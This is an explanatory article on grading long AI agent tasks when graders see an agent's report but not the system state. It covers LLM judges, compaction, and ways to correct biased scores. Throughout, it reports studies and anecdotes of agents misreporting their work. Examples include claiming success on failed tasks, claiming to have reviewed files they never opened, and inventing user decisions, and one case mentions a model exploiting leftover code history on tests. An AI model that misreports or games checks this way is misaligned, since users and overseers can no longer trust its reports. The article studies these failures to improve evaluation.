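# Grading long AI agent tasks when the grader sees the output but not the system state

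## What does a grader see when an agent finishes a long task?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software, called its tools. After receiving an instruction, the model repeatedly picks an action, such as running a command, editing a file or filling in a web form, and reads the result before picking the next one. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and one attempt at a task from beginning to end is a run. *ClawGym II* (2026), a paper on training such agents, describes an agent task as an instruction together with a stateful environment, which is a workspace of files, code and running services that keeps the agent's changes. The result of the work is the final state of that workspace, which might include a new document or a repaired program.

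Developers grade agent runs to compare models, catch faults before release and produce rewards for training later models. A grader is the program, language model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. A grader needs only the answer to grade a quiz question. An agent that has spent hours working on databases, files and services leaves behind a final message and a changed system, but many graders see little beyond the message.

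### Output, transcript and system state

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial, or run, as one attempt at it. The transcript is the complete record of the trial: messages, tool calls, tool results and any recorded reasoning. The outcome is the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked", while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts the same distinction.

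System state is the actual condition of the databases, files, settings and services the agent worked on. The term is safer than "outcome", which is easy to confuse with "output". The output is the agent's final message and any report or file it delivers at the end.

The transcript combines the agent's own prose with material that other software returned, such as an error message, a row count or a screenshot of a web page. Some test designers therefore collect evidence from several places. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 300 agent tasks, keeps the trace of the agent's actions, the logs of the services it called and a snapshot of the environment after the run. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) similarly has separate checks on what the agent did, what it said and what files it created.

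An invented task shows what is at stake. A company asks an agent to move 12,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The service that customers use must keep running, the agent may delete the old copy only after it has a verified backup, and at the end it must report. Two runs close with the same report, word for word:

> All 12,000 customer records are now in the new database. The service stayed online throughout. I verified a full backup before deleting the old copy.

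In the first run, the agent wrote a backup file, restored it into an empty scratch database, compared the result with the old database, and then deleted the old database. In the second, the disk filled up while the backup command was running, which left an incomplete file with 7,400 records. The agent listed the directory, found a file with the right name and today's date, and deleted the old database. The new database is complete in both cases, so nobody at the company would notice a difference until they needed the backup.

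| Evidence | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The report above | The same report |
| Screenshot of the customer site | Site works | Site works |
| Transcript | Backup, test restore, comparison of all 12,000 records, deletion | Backup, disk-full error, directory listing, deletion |
| System state | Backup restores to 12,000 records | Backup restores to 7,400 records |

A grader that receives only the report gets the same input for both runs. If it passes both, it commits a false pass (a failed run graded as a success), and if it fails both, it commits a false fail. A grader whose verdicts vary from one reading to the next may grade both runs correctly, but only by luck. A more capable grader would not help, because the two reports are identical. The company could require the agent to attach the log of a test restore, which would help by changing the output the grader sees.

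The transcript distinguishes these two runs, but it would do so less clearly if the backup software had dropped the records without printing an error. The second transcript would then lack a test and show no sign of damage, and only someone who tried to restore the file would learn how many records it held.

### Where the line falls depends on access

A delivered file is both output and part of the system state. If the task is to produce a spreadsheet, the agent hands over a file that the grader can open. The sentence "I have saved the workbook" is only a claim about that file, and the grader has to open the workbook to check it.

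What the grader sees varies between tests, sometimes by design. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) contains 70 workplace questions about spreadsheets. The grader scores only the agent's final message and ignores any files the agent creates, because the test is meant to measure comprehension separately from file production. To check an answer, the grader may open the original workbook and run code on it. It misses little, since the task is to find facts in a file it can open.

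Graders need more evidence when a task changes something. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) is OpenAI's benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for consumer errands such as managing finances or finding childcare. Its main grader receives the final response, the files the agent created and a "backend state diff", which records what changed in the simulated websites between the start and the end of the run. The instructions require the grader to verify that every file the agent claims to have made exists, and to give credit only for actions the agent completed.

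A confirmation page is a harder case. When an agent buys something and the shop displays "Order confirmed", those words carry more weight than the agent's own statement because the shop's software produced them. But the order itself is a record in the shop's database, and the page can appear even when that record is wrong or missing. Anthropic points to WebArena, a benchmark built on self-hosted websites, which for this reason checks the backend to confirm that an order went through instead of relying on the page. A screenshot of the page is indirect evidence of the state, and its worth depends on how reliably that shop's pages match its records.

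### Programs, language models and people

A state check is a program that reads the system state directly and tests it against a written condition. *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates simulated business environments, grades this way wherever it can, applying fixed rules to the final contents of the database. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, as Anthropic notes, but they can reject a valid result if it takes a form nobody expected. Not every grading program reads the state, and one that only searches the final message for the word "completed" has no more information than any other reader of that message.

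An LLM judge is a language model used as a grader, reading an output or a transcript. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write its basic form as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the accompanying material (a scoring guide, say, or a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. Everything the judge can use is in x and C. Workspace files, database records, the condition of a graphical interface and live web pages lie outside unless somebody has copied them in. In the migration example, x is the three-sentence report and C is the task description, and the backup file is in neither.

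Designers can instruct such a judge to be sceptical. *WorkFactory* (2026) includes the rule "A submission's claim that it is correct is not proof" in its prompt for comparing two professional deliverables. This rule stops the judge from rewarding confidence, but the judge still can't use it to determine which of two equally confident reports is true.

Human graders often work from the same limited material. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) hired professionals to grade work in 44 occupations. The graders saw the original request and reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. They noticed that some models often promised a deliverable and then failed to provide it, which they could catch because the file was missing from what they were given. If a model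 had promised to change a client's database and then failed to do so, nothing would have looked missing.

Yang and colleagues had 17 trainers grade 30 runs of one model. The trainers' mean score was 83.61% and the automated grader's was 84.20%, with a correlation of 0.864 across the runs. This agreement is reassuring about how the automated grader applies the scoring guide, though the sample is small. But human and automated graders could also agree if both were reading a false report, so their agreement doesn't show that they had access to what the agent actually did.

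### Why the state is out of reach

The system state often belongs to a third party. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 153 tasks across 144 live websites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. Agents can't be allowed to place real orders, so the software captures the final request that would commit a purchase and blocks it before it reaches the shop. This leaves no final state to check, so an LLM judge compares the run with a human's run on the same task, using session video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages, its browser actions and the captured request. The captured request is strong evidence of what the agent tried to submit, but it doesn't show whether the shop would have accepted it. *ClawBench* also excludes tasks with several irreversible steps in a row, because blocking one request would not contain them.

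Graders can't inspect some other systems because they hold private data. To check whether an agent paid a bill or moved a medical appointment, a grader would need access to someone's bank account or patient portal. In their first version, Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that require personal data or proprietary software. Yang and colleagues wanted personal tasks, so they had contributors replace identifying details with synthetic ones and built simulated sites for the agents to act on. The grader can read the backend of these sites, but the agent is tested on a replica.

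Even when the tester owns the whole environment, it may be gone by the time anyone has a question. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a common cycle in which the test software starts a fresh container (an isolated, disposable computing environment) for each task, runs the agent, captures the state afterwards and tears the container down. Testers have good reason to start clean, since Anthropic found Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the code history left over from earlier trials. But whatever the capture step omitted disappears with the container. If it recorded that a backup file existed but not its contents, nobody can later try restoring from it. The simulated worlds in *AgentMercury* are fully deterministic, so a tester can rebuild the final state by replaying the agent's actions,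 which isn't possible with live services.

Having experts inspect a running system would also cost more. Reviewing documents already took GDPval's experts more than an hour per comparison, and inspection would require keeping the system running, giving them accounts on it and paying for the extra time.

### What length adds

"Long-horizon" has no agreed threshold. Patwardhan and colleagues use the term for tasks that take an expert seven hours on average, with some running to several weeks. Others go by the length of the agent's own record. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on office tasks averaging 58.5 rounds of action and about 123,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and on programming tasks averaging 19.4 rounds and under 9,000 tokens, and classes both as long-horizon. The second sense is more useful for grading because it tracks how much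 happens before the agent writes its report.

An agent's final report does not grow in proportion to the task. A migration may take hundreds of tool calls and still end in a three-sentence report that omits most of what the agent did. The transcript does grow, and the grader then struggles to read it. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) describes this problem for LLM judges of web agents. A judge that sees only the final screenshot misses crucial intermediate steps, but all the screenshots together can exceed what the model can take in. The paper's own judge works from a selection of key screenshots, so the selection step determines what counts as important before the judge reaches a verdict.

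A language model can attend to a limited amount of text at once, and a long run exceeds that limit. The usual remedy is compaction, which *Slipstream* (2026) describes as a process where the agent pauses, a model summarizes the history so far, and the agent continues with the summary in place of the original. Agent systems now do this routinely, well before they reach the limit. So by the end of a long run, the agent may be writing its report from summaries of work it can no longer see in full.

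Chen and colleagues measured how often agents still finish a task after their history is compressed. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway, and had another model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the same environment, with only as many further actions as the original run had needed. The success rate fell to 56.7% on average across twelve summarising models, and to 68.5% with the best one. These conditions are harsh, because the compression is severe and any repeated step uses up an action the agent may need to finish. The experiment measured whether agents finished their tasks, not whether their reports were true.

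In some failures, the summary left things out, and the agent repeated work until it ran out of actions. In others, the summary presented tentative evidence as a settled conclusion, and the agent stopped too early. This second pattern directly affects reports. In the migration example, "backup written, still to be verified" would become "backup verified", and the agent would report this to the company with nothing left in its working text to contradict it. The agent can make such a false report without intending to deceive. Common compaction prompts make this mistake easier. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most call for decisions and next steps, which puts plans alongside observations in the same summary. Compaction can also fail outright. In one training campaign described in *T1* (2026), 98.3% of attempts at a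 full summary failed. The agents kept only a short fragment of their history and redid work they had already completed.

The files were more useful than the summaries. In another experiment on the programming tasks, Chen and colleagues gave the agent no history or summary, only the code as it stood three quarters of the way through the original run. The agent finished 71.9% of the tasks, compared with 15.6% when it started from the untouched code with the same small budget. Much of the progress was therefore preserved in the repository, where a grader with access could also see it.

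## How often do agents claim success that the record contradicts?

In the second migration run, the agent reported a verified backup, but both the system state and the agent's transcript contradict that report. Researchers have counted both kinds of contradiction under different names.

A false success is a run in which the agent claims completion and the system state shows otherwise. An overclaim is a final response that reports work the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. The second migration run is both, but a run can be one without the other. If an agent skips the test restore but reports doing it, that is an overclaim even when the backup is good and the run is not a false success. An agent that runs a weak test on a damaged backup and truthfully reports that it passed has produced a false success without overclaiming.

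### False success on two benchmarks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for false successes in runs that benchmark programs had already graded. Most of the runs came from tau2-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer-service customer and uses software tools to change bookings, orders and accounts. When the conversation ends, a program compares the state of the environment with the required end state and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's public leaderboard supplied 9,876 runs by eight model families. Of these runs, 8,146 had succeeded and 1,730 had failed.

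The reward shows which runs failed but not what the agent told the customer, so Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for two sets of text patterns. These were claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set", and admissions or hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". Advani counted 616 failed runs as false successes because the last message matched the first set and not the second. Another 753 were honest failures, and the remaining 361 matched both sets or neither.

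These patterns are crude, since "has been" also appears in many sentences that claim nothing about the task. On a sample of 200 sorted runs, human labels agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86. But the sample left out the ambiguous runs, which make up a fifth of all failures, and some of those may also be false successes.

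False success accounted for 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail domains but only 3% in telecom. In airline and retail, only the agent can change the system. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on it and can check whether a repair worked. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check the result. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and telecom troubleshooting differs from changing a flight in other ways.

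False success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30% to 35% of those of the two Anthropic models and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it acts. In its false successes, that reasoning was mostly an argument that the requested action should have worked, with no check of whether it had. This is evidence from one model on one benchmark, so it doesn't settle whether reasoning helps in general.

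In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. They write "success" or "fail" to a database field when they finish, so the text patterns aren't needed to identify their claims. Separate tests check the state of the apps. Advani excluded two agent designs that write "success" regardless of the outcome, along with runs that stopped without writing any status. This left 1,879 failed runs, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

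That percentage depends heavily on which runs are excluded. The two remaining designs also produced 1,042 runs that stopped with no status, and counting those as failures without a claim would lower the share to about 49%. These agents wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 70% of those claims were false. The corresponding figure on tau2-bench is about 7%, assuming every successful run also ended with a claim of completion.

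AppWorld's public runs come from GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are all old models, so the 75.8% is weak evidence of how often a current agent would falsely claim success. The data are better evidence that false success is not a by-product of the text patterns, since neither the claim nor the test result depends on interpreting prose.

False claims were also most common on the easiest tasks, at 88.2% of failures on the lowest difficulty level and 70.1% on the highest. On easy tasks, many of the agents that falsely claimed success had stopped early. As a group, they averaged 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. The share of failures with false claims also differed by app. It was 94.5% for tasks on the simulated Spotify and 65.2% on the simulated Amazon, where Advani suggests that an order that was never placed is harder to hide.

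### LLM judges follow the closing message

To test whether an LLM judge could have caught these runs, Advani gave five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) about 300 tau2-bench runs. In the basic condition, each judge read the whole transcript, including tool results, so it saw much more than the output. Four other conditions removed the closing message, removed all of the agent's prose, supplied a checklist or asked for a turn-by-turn review. Advani combined the judge's verdict and stated confidence into a suspicion score s for each run.

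The study reports the results as AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". There is a simpler way to read it. Pick one false success F and one true success T at random. The AUROC is the probability that the judge finds F more suspicious than T, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s(F) > s(T)) + ½ P(s(F) = s(T))

A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks the false success as more suspicious scores 1. The best combination of judge and instructions was Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the transcript without the closing message, which scored 0.640, compared with 0.576 when it read the full transcript. Adding the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions, gave a score of 0.632.

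The judges scored runs that ended with a claim of completion 0.27 to 0.36 more favourably, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the judges consistently rated the honest failures worse, though both groups had failed the same test. A judge reading the second migration transcript would see the disk-full error, but the sentence about a verified backup could still tip its verdict towards a pass. The judges answered a single prompt and could not query the database, so the result doesn't rule out better judge designs.

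In the matching AppWorld test, the best judge scored 0.54, which shows that judges could not tell false claims of success from admissions of failure by looking at a list of app calls. It does not show that they missed failures. Every run in the test had failed, and the judges were asked whether the agent completed its task, so a judge that correctly failed every run with the same confidence would score 0.5.

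### Counting words works better, within limits

Much simpler classifiers did better on tau2-bench. Advani trained them on the words and word pairs in each run, giving more weight to those that are rare across the collection. On tasks that did not appear in training, they separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC of about 0.83, and a fine-tuned neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The simple classifiers take about a millisecond per run, while a call to a judge takes roughly four seconds.

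The detector was not just rediscovering the text patterns that supplied its labels, because it did almost as well without the closing message (0.924) as with it (0.934) on an easier random split of the data. But it recognises the typical wording of failed runs and does not verify that the task was done. A detector trained on airline runs and tested on retail, or the reverse, scored only 0.69. Adding up to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised this to 0.83, so somebody has to check the system state for a sample of runs before the detector can be useful.

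If a company sent the most suspicious 10% of runs to human reviewers, the detector would catch 72% of false successes, and half of its alarms would be false. The best judge caught 13% at the same flag rate. These catch rates are not directly comparable, although the study presents them side by side, because the two sets of test runs contain different shares of false successes. That share equals the flag rate times the precision (the fraction of alarms that are correct), divided by the catch rate, which gives about 7% for the detector's test runs and about 45% for the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of them. The detector still has the advantage, because the gap in AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, but the difference between 72% and 13% overstates that advantage.

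### Reviews of files the agent never opened

An agent can falsely claim to have done work that doesn't change the system's state, such as reading. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who asked the coding agent Claude Code to go through 80 files one by one. Claude Code said it had done all 80 and provided a full report, but it had opened only 11.

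That is a second-hand anecdote. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested the same behaviour systematically, with a suite called OverclaimBench. It has five scenarios, each of which asks for a one-page brief on a body of files:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files)
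- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next stretch of work (519 files)

The tasks are feasible, since nothing is broken or missing and each collection fits in the context window of every proprietary model tested. The prompt also asks the agent to report how it scoped its review. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, with 20 runs per scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, leaving 1,140 runs in total.

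A program then searched the transcripts and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to that file appeared in a tool result from the main agent or a helper, which is a generous standard. An LLM judge sorted the incomplete reviews by comparing the agent's final message and report with the list of untouched files. This task was far easier than that of Advani's judges, who had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong. Smyth and colleagues repeated the judging eight times on each of the 774 incomplete runs, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs.

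Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they did not disclose the gap. In total, 80.4% of incomplete runs were misleading (the two figures sum to 80.3% because of rounding). This share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents misled users both by making false claims and by leaving out what they had not read. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one proof of 240 and reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had touched only 136 of them, and compiling a file does not mean reading it. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but its misleading share rises to 75.6% when the reviews that did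 not disclose the gap are included. Claude Opus 5 gave an honest account in one run of the proof review, saying that it had read 74 proofs line by line and naming the unread ones as the main gap in its report.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, such as an alarm for a fraud-detection system with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects they should have found, against 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not, so unread files explain most of the misses, and the false claim itself probably does not cause them. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of these runs were in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

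The rates come from reviews that Smyth and colleagues deliberately made long and tedious. They used large collections and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. On the other hand, the one-line standard misses some shallow reading, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.

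The definition of an overclaim doesn't depend on intent. An agent may report that it read files it didn't read because training rewarded confident reports, or because its compacted history no longer showed what it had skipped. Both cases count as overclaims, so the count measures false or misleading reports and shouldn't be quoted as a rate of lying.

### Ordinary coding sessions

Neither benchmark measures how often this happens to people who use agents for everyday work. Redwood Research's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that oversell their work, but warns that its author's use is unusual. He often gives agents tasks that are very hard or difficult to check and leaves them to run unattended, which he thinks makes the problem more common and more visible.

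*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 post from the research group Transluce, covers about 8,600 real sessions. Some come from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of coding-agent sessions by open-source developers, and the rest come from the group's own work. An LLM judge read each transcript for overselling, which the researchers define as writing that would lead a reasonable person who read only the agent's prose to think the work was more complete or better verified than the transcript supports.

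Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions and 0.1% of the group's own. Including milder cases raises the rates to 34.7% and 5.7%. Overselling counts as severe only if it has serious consequences, such as untested code going live under a false report, or if the conduct is flagrant. In one severe case, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent wrote up a list of decisions that the user had never made. In a milder case, the agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it.

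The rates from all these studies look contradictory until one asks what each is a share of.

| What was counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False success, tau2-bench | 1,730 failed runs | 35.6% |
| False success, tau2-bench | all 9,876 runs | 6.2% |
| False success, AppWorld | 1,879 failed runs with a stated result | 75.8% |
| Misleading report, OverclaimBench | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
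| Misleading report, OverclaimBench | all 1,140 runs | 54.6% |
| Any overselling, open-source developers | 4,788 sessions | 34.7% |
| Severe overselling, open-source developers | 4,788 sessions | 1.8% |
| Any overselling, Transluce's own work | 3,627 sessions | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling, Transluce's own work | 3,627 sessions | 0.1% |

The two benchmark studies start from runs that went wrong and examine what the agent said about them. The session study includes every session, including many in which the agent did the work and had nothing to hide. This lowers its rates, and the severity filter lowers them much further. Other features push the rate up. A session can contain many requests, and it counts if the agent makes a single misleading statement, even on a side issue and even if the agent corrects it later. The judge also counts any claim of verification that has no evidence behind it,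 whether or not the claim is false. However, the researchers found it hard to catch agents that mislead by leaving something out, which is a large part of what OverclaimBench counts. The two rates are therefore not comparable, even though the session study's 34.7% is close to the 35.9% of all OverclaimBench runs that contain an explicit overclaim.

Changing the denominator can reverse a finding. In a further experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to hand parts of the review to subagents (additional agents that the main agent directs) or forbade it. With subagents, the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the misleading share of all reviews fell from 46% to about 31%, because the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. A manager deciding whether to allow subagents needs the share of all reviews,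 while the share of incomplete reviews helps someone who already knows that a review is incomplete and wonders whether this is disclosed in the report.

The same method also gave a session rate six times higher for the open-source developers than for Transluce's staff. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 3,741 of the 4,788 open-source sessions. People choose different models for different jobs, so the researchers advise against using these data to compare models.

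In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions and counted only the problems that developers objected to. Smyth and colleagues cite the study's finding that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of these episodes. This figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often false reports occur per session. The overall rate of problems fell over time while the share involving inaccurate reports grew, which could happen because other faults declined faster. The method also misses false reports that developers believed, since they had no reason to object to them.

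## How far can missing state distort a score?

Suppose the company rehearses its migration 100 times on fresh copies of the old database, and every run ends with the same three-sentence report. The backup is sound in 70 runs and damaged in the other 30. A grader that reads only the reports can't tell these runs apart. If it passes every run, it makes 30 false passes, and if it fails every run, it makes 70 false fails. A grader that passes each run with probability a makes 30a + 70(1 − a) errors on average, which is never less than 30.

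The grader with the fewest errors passes every run, so it reports a success rate of 100% when the true rate is 70%. A grader that ignored the reports and passed 70% of runs at random would get the score right on average, but it would make about 42 errors, and its verdicts wouldn't help the company tell which backups to trust.

### The minimum error

Most batches contain more than one report. Let x stand for everything the grader sees of a run. Among the runs that produce a given x, some succeeded and some failed, and the grader can't separate them. The best it can do is give the verdict that fits the larger group and be wrong about the smaller one. Adding up the smaller groups gives

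minimum error = Σₓ min( P(x, success), P(x, failure) )

where P(x, success) is the share of all runs that produce x and succeed. Statisticians call this the Bayes error. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) gives an equivalent form, the average over x of the smaller of the two conditional probabilities, and notes that no classifier can have a lower error.

In a more varied batch of 100 migrations, again with 70 successes, the sum might look like this:

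| Report | Successful runs | Failed runs | Unavoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a verified backup | 45 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims a verified backup and attaches a test-restore log | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Admits that the backup is incomplete | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The minimum number of errors falls from 30 to 16 because some reports now contain information about the backup. The best grader passes the first two kinds of report and fails the third, for a score of 86%.

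The minimum in the formula doesn't depend on the grader's ability. A stronger judge may get closer to it, but can't go below it without seeing more than x. The same holds for a panel of judges, since a majority vote among graders that read only x also depends only on x.

Judges on a panel can also make the same mistakes as each other, even when no state is missing. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven model families on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had kept the same error rates but made their errors independently, the panel would have scored about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel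 by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

The judges fell short because they tended to make the same mistakes. Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, even though they saw each item in full. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. In the migration example, every judge would also read the same false sentence about the backup, and even judges that reasoned in very different ways would have no way to correct it.

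### Real reports carry traces

Missing state can distort a score most when failed and successful runs produce identical reports, but the wording often differs a little. Advani's word-counting classifiers used such differences to beat every LLM judge. The judges therefore failed to use information in the text, and a better judge could avoid some of their errors.

The traces allow only a small reduction in the number of errors, because false successes were rare in the classifier's test runs, at about 7%. A grader that passes all these runs makes about seven errors in 100. When the classifier flags the most suspicious 5% of runs, 72% of its flags are correct and it catches 51% of the false successes. Failing the flagged runs would reduce the total to about five errors in 100. At a flag rate of 10%, half the flags are wrong, so failing the flagged runs would add as many false fails as it removed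 false passes, leaving the total at about seven. A better classifier might reduce errors further, since nothing suggests that this one has reached the minimum.

The traces also depend on wording, which can change, so anyone who relies on them has to keep checking that they still exist. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote admissions of failure in the style of confident completions, and this flipped the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. A classifier trained on runs from 2024 models had an AUROC of only 0.73 on runs from newer models.

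### From error rates to a score

The effect on a score follows from three quantities. Let p be the true success rate, t the share of successful runs that the grader passes, and f the share of failed runs that it passes. Successes contribute tp to the pass rate and failures contribute f(1 − p), so the observed pass rate q is

q = tp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

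Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The formula requires t and f to differ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states explicitly. If a grader passes failures as often as successes, every agent has the same expected score, and p cannot be calculated from it.

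Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, measured both rates for a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific desktop software. This judge saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. The benchmark's own program, which reads the state of the applications, supplied the reference results. The agent succeeded in 23.7% of 169 runs, or 40 runs. The judge passed 60.0% of the successes and 24.8% of the failures, which works out at 24 of 40 and 32 of 129. In total it passed 56 runs, or 33%:

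q = 0.600 × 0.237 + 0.248 × 0.763 ≈ 0.331

p = (0.331 − 0.248) / (0.600 − 0.248) ≈ 0.237

The second line gives the exact true rate only because t, f and q all come from the same runs. The score is about nine points too high even though the judge rejected two in every five successes. The judge also passed a quarter of the failures, and failures were so much more common than successes that they made up more than half of its passes.

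The ScienceBoard judge would give 24.8% (f) to an agent that always failed and 60.0% (t) to one that always succeeded. Every real score falls between those two figures, so a true improvement of ten points would appear as 3.5, which makes progress hard to see. Lee and colleagues show that a raw score is too high when the true success rate p is below f / (f + 1 − t) and too low when p is above it. For this judge, the crossover is at 38%.

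The correction needs t and f, and nobody can learn these from outputs alone. Somebody has to establish the true result for a sample of runs, by reading the system state or by some other reliable means. The size of that sample matters a great deal, because dividing by t − f magnifies any error in the two rates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. When the judge has graded so many new runs that q is practically exact, it reduces to

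Var(p) ≈ [ (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² t(1 − t)/m₁ ] / (t − f)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failed and successful runs in the checked sample. With ScienceBoard's 129 failures and 40 successes, the corrected success rate has a 95% margin of about 19 points either way. An estimate of 24% would be compatible with anything from 5% to 43%, however many new runs the judge had graded.

The 169 state checks alone measure this agent's success rate to within about six points, so anyone who already has them should use them directly. The correction is meant for unchecked runs, perhaps from a newer agent, and it works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on them as on the checked runs.

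### When the judge is kinder to one agent

Suppose a grader scores two agents and passes 90% of each agent's successes. Agent A succeeds more often than Agent B and usually admits its failures. Agent B describes many of its failures as successes, so the grader passes more of B's failures than A's.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate p | 40% | 30% |
| Successes passed, t | 90% | 90% |
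| Failures passed, f | 10% | 40% |
| Score q | 0.36 + 0.06 = 42% | 0.27 + 0.28 = 55% |
| Corrected with its own f | 40% | 30% |
| Corrected with a pooled f | 25% | 45% |

The worse agent scores 13 points higher. The gap in f between the two agents is plausible. In Advani's customer-service runs, the share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% to 79% depending on the model, and a grader that accepted every such report would have values of f close to those shares.

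The last row assumes the company checks 100 runs of each agent and pools the results to estimate a single f. Together the agents have 130 failures, of which the grader passed 34, so the pooled f is 26%. Using it for both agents widens B's false lead from 13 points to 20. As long as t exceeds f, a shared correction cannot restore the right order, because it applies the same linear formula to both scores. Dividing by t − f also widens the gap between them.

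Lee and colleagues argue that the rates can carry over to a new set of answers, even one with a different mix of right and wrong, provided the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. This condition is hard to meet when the judge reads an agent's account of its own work, because the verdict then also depends on how the agent describes a failure. The rates also vary with the tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of general desktop tasks, the judge from the ScienceBoard example passed 75.0% of successes and 27.9% of failures. This gave a score of about 49%, when the true success rate was 44%. Applying the ScienceBoard correction there would increase the error from five points to 24.

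Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversed ranking in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, and two LLM judges graded the answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind with one judge and 11.5 with the other. A correction shared by both models widened the gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers, for which t − f was 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

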